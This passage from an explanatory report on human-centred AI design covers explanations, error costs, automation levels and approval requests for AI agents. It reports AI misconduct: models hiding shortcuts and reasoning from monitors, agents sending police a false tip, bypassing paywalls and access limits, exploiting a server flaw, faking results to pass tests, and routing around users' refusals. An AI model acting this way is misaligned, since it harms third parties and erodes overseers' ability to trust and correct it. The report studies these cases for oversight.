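Sources help in a similar way if people open them. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources, participants who clicked on at least one source got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who clicked on none. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. They also spent a little over two minutes on each question, about twice as long as the others. Most participants decided that checking sources was not worth the effort, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. Kim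 and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, so that people see them before they feel satisfied.

An explanation is most likely to help when checking it takes less effort than working out the answer, and when the reader knows enough to check it. A hiker can check an explanation based on the number of points on a leaf by counting them. A patient told that a shadow on a scan suggests cancer cannot check this without training, so this sort of explanation is much more useful to a doctor.

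Suppose the email filter hides a message from a user's landlord, who has just changed email address, and labels it "you have never answered this sender". Anyone who reads the label will understand what went wrong and can correct it. A label reading "our system considers many signals" would also be true, but it would give the user nothing to check. Neither label helps a user who never looks at the hidden mail.

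### Written reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. Because this text comes before the answer and can help to produce it, it may show how the model reached its conclusion better than a chatbot's usual explanation does. ChatGPT wrote Theta's explanations, by contrast, to defend answers that the researchers had already chosen.

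Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Many took its responses as at least a rough account of how it had reached its answers, especially when it listed steps or gave sources. Three people who knew a lot about language models disagreed strongly. One said that the developers had trained ChatGPT to produce "answers that look like an explanation". Kim and colleagues point out that users have no reliable way to tell whether such an account is true.

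Readers often miss even visible flaws in an AI's reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture and a description of a social situation, with an AI's moral verdict and its written reasoning. The researchers had taken sound reasoning and spoiled most of it by leaving out an important step, inserting a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants then answered whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

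About 69% of people noticed a contradiction and 66% an invented detail, but only 39% noticed a missing step. Nearly 16% reported an error when the reasoning had none, so the 39% probably includes some lucky guesses. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the unaltered reasoning of six AI models.

People who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system more and report fewer errors. Confident wording, such as "without doubt", also made people less likely to report an error, but it did not noticeably change their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system. A team that measured only trust would have missed the effect on error reporting.

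Moral questions are a hard test, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody can look up the answer. A person with better reasons of their own can also reasonably agree with a verdict whose stated reasoning is poor. But the researchers asked people directly whether there was an error, which probably made them look harder for one than they would in ordinary use.

### When the reasoning leaves something out

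A missing step is even harder to notice when the model has learned to leave it out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended reading models' reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave. They also warned that the ability to monitor models this way may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. In October 2026, Google provided a clear example of what they were worried about.

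During training, a model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns to do more of whatever scores well. Sometimes it learns a shortcut to a high score, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Developers penalise shortcuts when they find them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which such a penalty accidentally affected the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions.

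*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results in which the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% during training. Anyone who relied on its reasoning would have thought that it was taking fewer shortcuts. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without a penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

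This was one small run, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained worth reading. Product teams could face a milder form of the same problem if they trained a model to produce reasoning that users rate highly. The model might learn to leave out the parts that worry users, which are often the parts they most need to see. Google's experiment shows how quickly a model's account of its work can diverge from what it did, but it did not test training on user ratings.

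In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as one of several changes that weaken people's ability to oversee AI. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The earlier models that AISI tested had managed only problems that would take a student about six minutes.

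AISI also told models to leave particular things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures for how often they do the same in ordinary use. A model's ability to solve a problem without writing out its reasoning also does not prove that the reasoning it does write is false. Still, the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than its authors had expected.

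Models' written reasoning will probably keep becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, because the decline comes partly from making models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training are also better at reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Later stages of training can give models more control over what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but it expects written reasoning to become less reliable in more intelligent models.

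This makes it hard to check Microsoft's rule 11, which says a system should make clear why it did what it did. Evaluators are supposed to check the rules by looking at the screen. They can see that a product displays its reasoning and judge whether the text is clear, but they cannot see whether the model left out a shortcut it took. Google found the unmentioned shortcuts by examining the model's solutions.

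## Failure: choosing, showing and recovering from errors

A product will sometimes be wrong, however well its decisions are explained, and its designers partly choose which mistakes it makes. For the email filter, they make that choice when they set the cut-off.

### False alarms and misses

Suppose 1,000 emails arrive and 50 of them are important. With a high cut-off, the filter flags 60 emails as important, and 40 of them are. It has raised 20 false alarms and missed 10 important emails. Precision is the share of flagged emails that are important, here 40 of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of important emails that the filter flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%.

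With a lower cut-off, the filter flags 120 messages, of which 48 matter. Recall rises to 96%, but precision falls to 40%. To choose between the two settings, the team has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing an important message, such as a letter from the landlord, is ten times as bad for the user as a false alarm, such as a flagged newsletter, the less precise filter is better.

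| Setting | Flagged | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 50 | none | 0% | 95.0% | 500 |
| High cut-off | 60 | 20 | 10 | 67% | 80% | 97.0% | 120 |
| Low cut-off | 120 | 72 | 2 | 40% | 96% | 92.6% | 92 |
| Flags everything | 1,000 | 950 | 0 | 5% | 100% | 5.0% | 950 |

Accuracy, the share of all messages that the filter sorts correctly, is a poor guide here. Because so few messages matter, a filter that never flags anything is 95% accurate. It scores higher than the filter with the low cut-off, although its errors do the user more than five times as much harm.

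Lowering the cut-off prevents 8 misses and adds 52 false alarms, so it is worth doing only if a miss does more than 6.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. If the model's confidence scores are accurate, the team can also calculate the best cut-off. Let *p* be the chance that a message matters, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss. Flagging the message has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*, and leaving it has an expected harm of *pM*. Flagging does less expected harm when *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss does 10 times as much harm as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 9%, so the filter should flag many messages that probably don't matter.

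Amershi and colleagues note that Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper turned this kind of calculation into a method for deciding whether software should act or wait for the user. The Microsoft team left the paper's principle about weighing costs out of its list. These costs are hard to determine because they vary between users. False alarms may also become more harmful as they accumulate, because someone who keeps finding newsletters at the top of the inbox may stop looking there. A team can learn about these costs only from the people who use the filter.

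### How Google sorts errors

*Errors + Graceful Failure*, the last chapter of Google PAIR's guidebook, begins with what users count as an error. A recommender that is useful 60% of the time may be a success or a failure, depending on its purpose. A new user of a music app may forgive irrelevant songs that would annoy them after a year of marking favourites.

Google uses the term "context error" for cases in which a system works as built but the user still sees a mistake, often because the system has made a wrong assumption about the user. For example, a calendar might add a flight from a confirmation forwarded by a friend, though the user isn't travelling, or a recipe app might keep suggesting dinner in the evening to someone who works nights and wants breakfast. To avoid such errors, Google advises that a running app ask whether the user wants to start the timer, instead of starting it just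 because the user is standing in the usual place.

Google says teams can address context errors by changing what the system does, or by improving the introduction to the product to "shift the user's perception of these situations from errors to expected behaviors". The second remedy is reasonable when the behaviour is useful but surprising. But it also takes less work, so a team in a hurry could use it to avoid fixing a feature that people don't want.

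A "failstate" occurs when the system has no right answer to give, as when someone photographs an animal that was not in the training data. Google wants the message in these cases to be specific. "No playlists yet" leaves the user stuck, but a request for three songs to build a playlist from shows them what to do. Google also describes mistakes that users don't notice. Some are harmless, but others, which it calls background errors, are not, as when a reader believes a wrong search result.

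The chapter then sorts errors by where they come from, since a team can't fix a mistake until it knows the cause.

| Source of the error | Google's example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Training data or the model | Inconsistent labels on berries lead a plant app to call strawberries raspberries | Let users correct the label |
| The user's input | Folders move around, so a habitual click opens the wrong one | Keep unpredictable AI output in one part of the screen |
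| Relevance | A travel app suggests "fun vacation activities" to someone flying to a funeral | Let users give feedback |
| Several systems at once | A smart thermostat and an energy meter send each other conflicting signals | Explain the connection and let the user set priorities |

This is a useful way to diagnose problems. Better labels would fix the strawberry error but would not help the mourner, whose travel app had the right city and dates. The suggested responses are weaker, because several rely on the user to help repair a product that has already failed them. For example, a feedback button in the travel app would mostly benefit later travellers.

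### Ways to recover

Google's main advice for helping users when a product fails is to give them a way to carry on. It compares the product to a waiter who offers Pepsi when the kitchen has run out of Coke, but thinks twice if the nearest alternative to a dish contains a common allergen. The higher the stakes, the more checking a substitute needs. Google rates health, safety and money as high stakes, and considers errors riskier when the user is a beginner or is multitasking.

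When an AI system fails, the easiest way forward is often to hand the task back to the user. Google adds the condition that the user needs to know what is happening, what to do next and how to do it. A navigation app that goes silent during rush hour in an unfamiliar city has technically returned control to the driver, but this could be dangerous.

Google also wants failure to be "safe, boring, and a natural part of the product", because some users will try to cause it. If an email app explained why it had let each spam message through, spammers could learn how to get past the filter. Withholding the explanation conflicts with the advice to explain errors as specifically as possible, so the team has to judge which is riskier.

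Microsoft's list covers recovery in rules 8, 9 and 10. Under rule 8, an unwanted service should be easy to dismiss or ignore. A participant in Amershi and colleagues' study credited a shop for putting its recommendations low on the page, where shoppers could scroll past them. Under rule 9, mistakes should be easy to correct. Another participant cited a voice assistant that displayed each new reminder with the words "Tap to Edit". Dismissal is enough when the AI's contribution was optional, but a reminder set for the wrong day needs correcting, because dismissing it would leave the user with no reminder.

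Under Rule 10, a system should do less when it is uncertain what the user wants, either by asking or by offering a reduced service. A phone keyboard follows the rule when it shows three or four possible words instead of inserting one. The rule works only if the system can detect its own uncertainty, which is difficult for an outsider to check. Participants found no examples of the rule, good or bad, in either social network, and one commented that judging it would take long use and some knowledge of how the system works internally.

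Google and Microsoft also want teams to plan for failure before launch. The worksheet for Google PAIR's chapter *Errors + graceful failure* allows about an hour for colleagues to brainstorm errors and half an hour to plan testing and monitoring. Microsoft's *Planning for Natural Language Failures with the AI Playbook* describes a tool with a similar purpose, which also gives designers, data scientists and engineers a common way to describe failures. Such exercises take little time, but they find only the errors that participants can imagine.

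### The eye clinics in Thailand

The strongest case for human-centred AI comes from a study that found errors by looking for them in clinics. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who were using Google's AI to screen for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't caught early.

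Thailand wanted to screen 60% of its people with diabetes each year, but it had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's system was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

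An earlier accuracy test, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), had used 25,326 images from Thailand's screening programme, all of them "gradable", meaning clear enough to assess. This was a sensible way to compare software with human graders, but it excluded the unclear images that later caused much of the trouble.

The researchers visited 11 clinics in two provinces over eight months. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images for low quality. Clinics then told those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't take time off work. Nurses sometimes believed that a rejected picture showed a healthy eye, and some wasted time retaking or editing it. The software also had to upload each image,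 and several clinics had slow internet. One nurse described patients who had waited since 6 a.m. at a clinic that screened only ten people in two hours.

The system did roughly what Microsoft's rule 10 recommends by giving no result when an image was too blurred for a confident one. This protected its accuracy, but the patient had to make a journey and perhaps lost a day's wages. A rejected image is neither a false alarm nor a miss, so precision and recall calculated only on gradable images leave out this burden. A team brainstorming for an hour might have thought of blurred photographs, but it could hardly have guessed how many there would be or how each one would affect a patient.

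The team changed the procedure in response. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review the rejected images together with the patient's medical records, and that clinics stopped referring everyone automatically. The system also helped nurses identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner. Beede told the magazine about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

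The study relied on observation and interviews, so it can't show how much the new procedure helped. It also came after Google had built and tested the model. The developers might have learned about the lighting if they had visited a few clinics before deciding which images to reject. Even so, the researchers found serious problems that the accuracy test could not have revealed, and Google published them.

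Paisan Ruamviboonsuk, who had also worked on the field study, and colleagues later published results from a larger trial, which ended in March 2020. They reported in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* that the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatened patients' sight. They included 7,651 patients and referred 2,412 (31.5%), some because of disease and others because of unreadable images or poor eyesight. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the trial, describes it as the system's first real-time use at the point of care in Thailand's national screening programme. The trial supports the system's accuracy in real clinics. But because specialists still checked every image as a safety measure, it doesn't establish whether Thailand could screen more people with the specialists it has, which was the original problem.

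### Errors that nobody notices

People can dismiss, correct or report an error only if they notice it. The nurses in Thailand knew when the system had failed because it gave them no result. But when a chatbot invents a tax rule and explains it fluently, the user may never find out that the rule is false.

Google PAIR tells teams that because users can't see background errors, "you don't need to worry about how to explain them" in the interface. It does warn that such errors can do serious damage if they last, and it asks for dedicated testing to find them. But the interface can also help people notice mistakes, for instance by linking to sources. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed about 80% of its wrong answers, so background errors are a central design problem for chatbots.

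Unnoticed errors also distort the feedback that both companies encourage teams to collect. Someone using the email filter sees every false alarm, which goes to the top of the inbox, but overlooks the misses, which stay further down. The user sees 72 mistakes and overlooks 2 with the low cut-off, compared with 20 seen and 10 overlooked with the high one. A team that counts complaints would probably choose the high cut-off, which is the worse filter given the harm assumed earlier for each type of error. To find the misses, someone has to read mail that the filter did not flag. The high cut-off leaves 10 misses among 940 such messages, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one.

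An error may also harm someone who never sees the product. Amershi and colleagues limit their rules to AI features "directly exposed to the end user", which is reasonable for a list about interfaces. But if the filter hides the landlord's letter, the landlord has no button to correct it and may conclude that the tenant is ignoring them.

### Actions on real websites

AI agents combine these problems because they can affect strangers while nobody is watching. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by the AI company Anthropic on 9 October 2026, describes things the company's Claude models did on real websites during tests and staff use. In one case, a model sent a police force a false tip about an unsolved murder.

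The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a page about a killing in Philadelphia and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description. It left the name and contact details blank.

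Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police in early October. The police found the tip marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

No user was present, so an edit button would not have helped. If the tip had reached a detective, the detective would have had no reason to suspect that software had written it. Deleting a false tip later would not recover the hours spent on it or undo the effect on a family who had heard there was a new witness.

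In a similar case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step. In other cases, models got past technical restrictions. One used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee. Another, unable to reach a tool it needed for a scientific analysis, exploited a flaw in a university's software to run commands on the server. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is almost the opposite of rule 10. The false tip fits that description less well, since Anthropic thinks the model was only producing sample content for its task, although the form was real.

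Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". The company is judging its own conduct, although it did publish the report itself. The cases also came mostly from tests and internal work, not finished products with designed interfaces. Like the police tip, another incident was discovered late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses that a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January 2026. Anthropic found out in August, because its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed it.

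The calculation behind the email filter's cut-off also applies to agents, but gives a much stricter cut-off. If a wrong submission does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, an agent should submit a form only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. But a model that mistakes a real form for an exercise may have complete confidence in submitting it, so a cut-off based on confidence would not stop it.

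Anthropic's response relied less on the model's judgement. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and it moved some tests offline. It also built tools that blocked all the reported cases in testing. Cutting off the internet works for a test, but an agent that books flights has to act on real websites. Designers can sometimes make such actions recoverable by delaying them, as email programs do when they hold a message for a few seconds after the user clicks "send". A delay would have prevented the false tip only if a person or other software had checked the form before it went to the police.

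## Control: who decides when the system acts

An email program that waits a few seconds before sending a message leaves the user in control only for those seconds. Engineers have long described such arrangements with a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out in 1978. Its ten levels of automation range from a person who does everything to a computer that acts without involving the person.

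### Ten levels of automation

The first two columns below summarise the levels Shneiderman lists in his 2020 paper. The third applies them to an email program that can answer a meeting invitation.

| Level | What the computer does | With a meeting invitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The user checks the calendar and replies |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Lists every possible reply |
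| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Offers "accept" and "suggest Thursday" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends accepting |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Accepts when the user clicks "OK" |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | Accepts after 30 seconds unless the user cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Accepts and tells the user |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Accepts and keeps a log that the user can open |
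| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Reports only the meetings it rates as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Accepts, and takes no instructions |

The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most in daily use. If the user is at lunch and doesn't respond to a suggestion to accept a meeting, the program does nothing at level 5 but accepts the meeting at level 6.

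On this scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman calls the scale "mind-limiting", though he admits repeating the idea in one of his own textbooks. The Society of Automotive Engineers uses a similar six-level scale for self-driving cars. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the original scale's level descriptions more seriously than expected. In the same year, he and two colleagues divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These stages make the scale less crude, because a program can do all the searching through a calendar and still let the user choose the time.

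### Shneiderman's two dimensions

Shneiderman's framework puts automation on one axis and human control on the other, which gives four combinations. He illustrates them with everyday examples and with four designs for giving a hospital patient pain relief.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano. The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, within safety limits | A phone camera. The patient squeezes a trigger, and software works out a suitable dose |
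| **Low human control** | A clock, a mousetrap. A drip delivers a fixed amount | An airbag, a pacemaker. A machine varies the dose by time of day, activity and body sensors |

Shneiderman doesn't want every product to combine high automation with high human control. An airbag must deploy too quickly for anyone to approve it, and a pianist wants to play without automation. But he argues that complex, poorly understood tasks need both, and the pain pump is a good example. The sensors in the fully automatic design cannot measure how much pain the patient feels, while a patient with full control could take an overdose. So the best design lets the patient request pain relief within safe dose limits. It also explains those limits to the patient, and a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps.

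Shneiderman also warns against too much automation and too much human control. Boeing's designers gave the 737 MAX an automatic system that relied on a single sensor, left the system out of the manual, and did not train pilots to override it. Too much human control can also kill people, so on some aircraft the pilot cannot engage reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

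"High human control" can mean control over each action, over the goal, or only over the off switch. An elevator passenger chooses the floor, and the machine does the rest. A phone user chooses the picture and can correct the focus. With the simpler trigger design, the patient decides when to ask for relief and, up to a limit, how much to receive. With the more automated trigger, the patient still decides when to ask, but the software sets the amount.

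Shneiderman is therefore right that people can keep control of the goal as automation increases. But the old scale still holds for individual actions, because people do not choose the actions that software takes without their approval. Giving up that control does little harm in an elevator, where passengers immediately notice if they arrive at the wrong floor. It does more harm when people cannot easily see what the machine did to reach the goal.

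### Acting, waiting or asking

Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, provides a rule for when software should act on its own, which the scale and the framework both lack. Horvitz wanted to combine the two sides of the 1997 debate. His example was LookOut, a program that added automatic scheduling to Microsoft's email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it waited, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

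Let *p* be that probability, *B* the benefit of acting when the user wants the action, and *L* the loss from acting when the user does not. Compared with waiting, acting has an expected value of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Acting is therefore worthwhile when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *B*), a threshold like the email filter's cut-off. If an unwanted appointment does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, then *L* = 3 and *B* = 1, and LookOut should act only when *p* is above 0.75.

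The threshold for acting changes with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. It does less harm on a large screen, where it covers less of the user's work. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold falls.

A third option is to ask, which is usually less useful than doing the right thing immediately but less annoying than doing the wrong thing. Suppose that asking has a value of 0.8 when the user wants the appointment and −0.4 when the user does not. LookOut should then do nothing when *p* is below about 0.33, ask when it is between 0.33 and 0.93, and act without asking only above 0.93. With the option to ask, the program offers help more often but acts on its own less often.

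Horvitz also studied when to offer help, and found that people preferred a longer delay after opening a longer message. If LookOut could not determine the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of picking a day. Users could set the thresholds. He does not report comparing people working with and without LookOut, so the paper is better evidence that the method is feasible than that it saves time.

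The rule has two weaknesses that matter more for today's AI agents. It counts only benefits and losses to the user, so a program that is certain its user wants an action could take it even if it harms someone else. It also assumes that people read the question and answer it properly. If someone clicks "yes" to everything, asking leads to the same mistakes as acting without asking, and also interrupts them.

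### Automating a task or assisting with it

Google PAIR bases the choice between automating a task and assisting with it on how people feel about the task. Its guidebook recommends automating work that is boring, repetitive, awkward or dangerous, or that people don't know how to do, ideally where they agree on the right way to do it. It recommends assisting when people enjoy the task, feel responsible for the outcome, face high stakes or have preferences that are hard to put into words. The same person may want automation on one day and not on another, such as someone who uses a rice cooker's automatic setting when in a hurry during the week but makes sushi rice by hand at the weekend.

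These criteria are sensible but often conflict, and the guidebook does not rank them. For example, a tax return is boring and many people don't know how to complete one, which favours automation. But mistakes are expensive and the taxpayer is legally responsible, which favours assistance. A team could divide the task, with software gathering the figures and the taxpayer checking and signing the return. Shneiderman criticises the guidebook for presenting automation and assistance as a choice, though he acknowledges that it also describes them as working together.

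The guidebook describes automated tasks as ones that people happily delegate because "they don't require oversight". It then says people should almost always have an option for oversight, such as being able to preview, test, edit or undo what the AI does. The second piece of advice is safer. But undo is a weaker protection than preview because it works only on reversible actions, such as moving an email to another folder. It doesn't help once a stranger has read an email that the program sent.

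Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control* covers longer-term control and says users should be able to turn a feature off, do the task manually, change preferences they expressed earlier, and reset the system to a version that has learned nothing about them. It also warns teams against reading too much into behaviour, because someone may click on something out of curiosity without wanting to see more like it.

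When users give feedback, the product should tell them what will change. A running app that says the next suggested run will have no hills is more useful than one that only thanks the user. Google admits that a "show less of this" button sometimes only filters what appears on the screen without changing the model, so the user has less control than the button appears to offer.

Google PAIR says people are more likely to trust a system when they have the right level of control over it. PAIR bases its advice partly on dozens of Google's user studies but keeps the details private, so outsiders cannot check how well the studies support the advice.

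### How much of an agent's work a person can check

When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because ChatGPT asks permission before important actions and users can interrupt it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that such features are not enough. An agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step. The user therefore hands over judgement about how to do the task as well as the work itself.

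They cite an earlier study in which researchers asked a system of five agents a trivia question: of the US cities where presidents were born, which two are farthest apart from west to east? The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to name two cities. Reading them would take about half an hour, and looking up the presidents' birthplaces might well be quicker.

Checking only the answer is faster but can miss a bad method. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on real research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at about average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The researchers found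 the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked. The same shortcut could easily give a wrong answer with another group of flies.

A well-chosen display can make checking easier. In another task, the agent had to work out when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. A fly's left and right front legs move alternately, so a researcher could plot both and quickly see whether the analysis was tracking the right thing. But the plot can still look fine when every label is attached to the wrong video frame, which can happen if the agent confuses programming languages that count from zero with those that count from one.

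Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the agent's abilities, can see what matters in its work, and have enough control to change it. In the systems they observed, developers mostly provided ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval requests. Adding a confirmation box is easier than designing a readable account of what an agent has done. Their fieldwork shows how errors escape a reviewer, but it covered laboratory tests of agents and did not measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

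### What approval requests do to attention

The best figures on approval requests come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. In its original design, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

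A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped paying attention. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them. To find out whether people are reading the requests, someone has to include a dangerous one and see whether they approve it.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on programming tasks in a test environment, and at some point the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

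Anthropic compared the testers with its "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so adding human review to the automatic check would have raised the total only slightly, to 943.

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own code. Someone protecting a company's customer database would probably check more carefully. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic also reports serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users were not randomly assigned to a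 mode and another AI model graded the harm.

In an earlier test, the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. Anthropic designed the check to see the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations could not lead it to approve an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

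*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study from outside Anthropic, found a similar pattern among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Habit is a plausible explanation, but the code may also have improved, or the reviewers may have learned which problems were worth raising.

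Some requests are also impossible to judge from what the user sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some overlap. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever the file contains.

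Refusing an agent's request does not always restore control either. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit. Other participants found that agents did more than they were asked to without breaking any permission rule.

Many people respond by turning the requests off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. People seem to grant more automatic approval as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that new users approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, citing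 the same Anthropic study, reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which could be a better use of their attention. The number of interruptions does not show whether they stopped the right actions.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, the operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, but still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong. Passi also co-wrote the Data & Society report, so the two publications are not independent.

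They argue that a user working with an agent has to pursue a goal and supervise the system at the same time. Approving routine steps makes the user's attention drift. Doing less of the work then weakens the skill needed to judge it, and beginners may never acquire that skill. Developers could make this worse by treating approvals as a sign of success when training new models. Tired reviewers approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, so the models may learn to produce more of them.

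The experiments on approval requests support the claim about attention, but the claim about lasting loss of skill is less certain. For that, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They describe this as initial evidence, and applying it to programmers who supervise agents for years would be a large extrapolation. In 2020, Shneiderman had already listed loss of skill and the difficulty of staying vigilant among the questions his human-centred AI framework had not resolved.

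Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both products and workplaces. An agent could group related actions into one review, or ask people to record their own view before showing its recommendation. Employers could rotate staff, enforce breaks, and have people regularly do the task without AI. They could also make sure the reviewer does not benefit from approving the work, and drop productivity targets that punish careful checking.

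Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's work, as Anthropic did with its testers, and give a break or more training to people who miss them. Unlike approval rates, this would measure oversight directly. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the results to judge performance. They support their measures with earlier research but do not test them together. Many of the measures would also use up some of the time that agents save.

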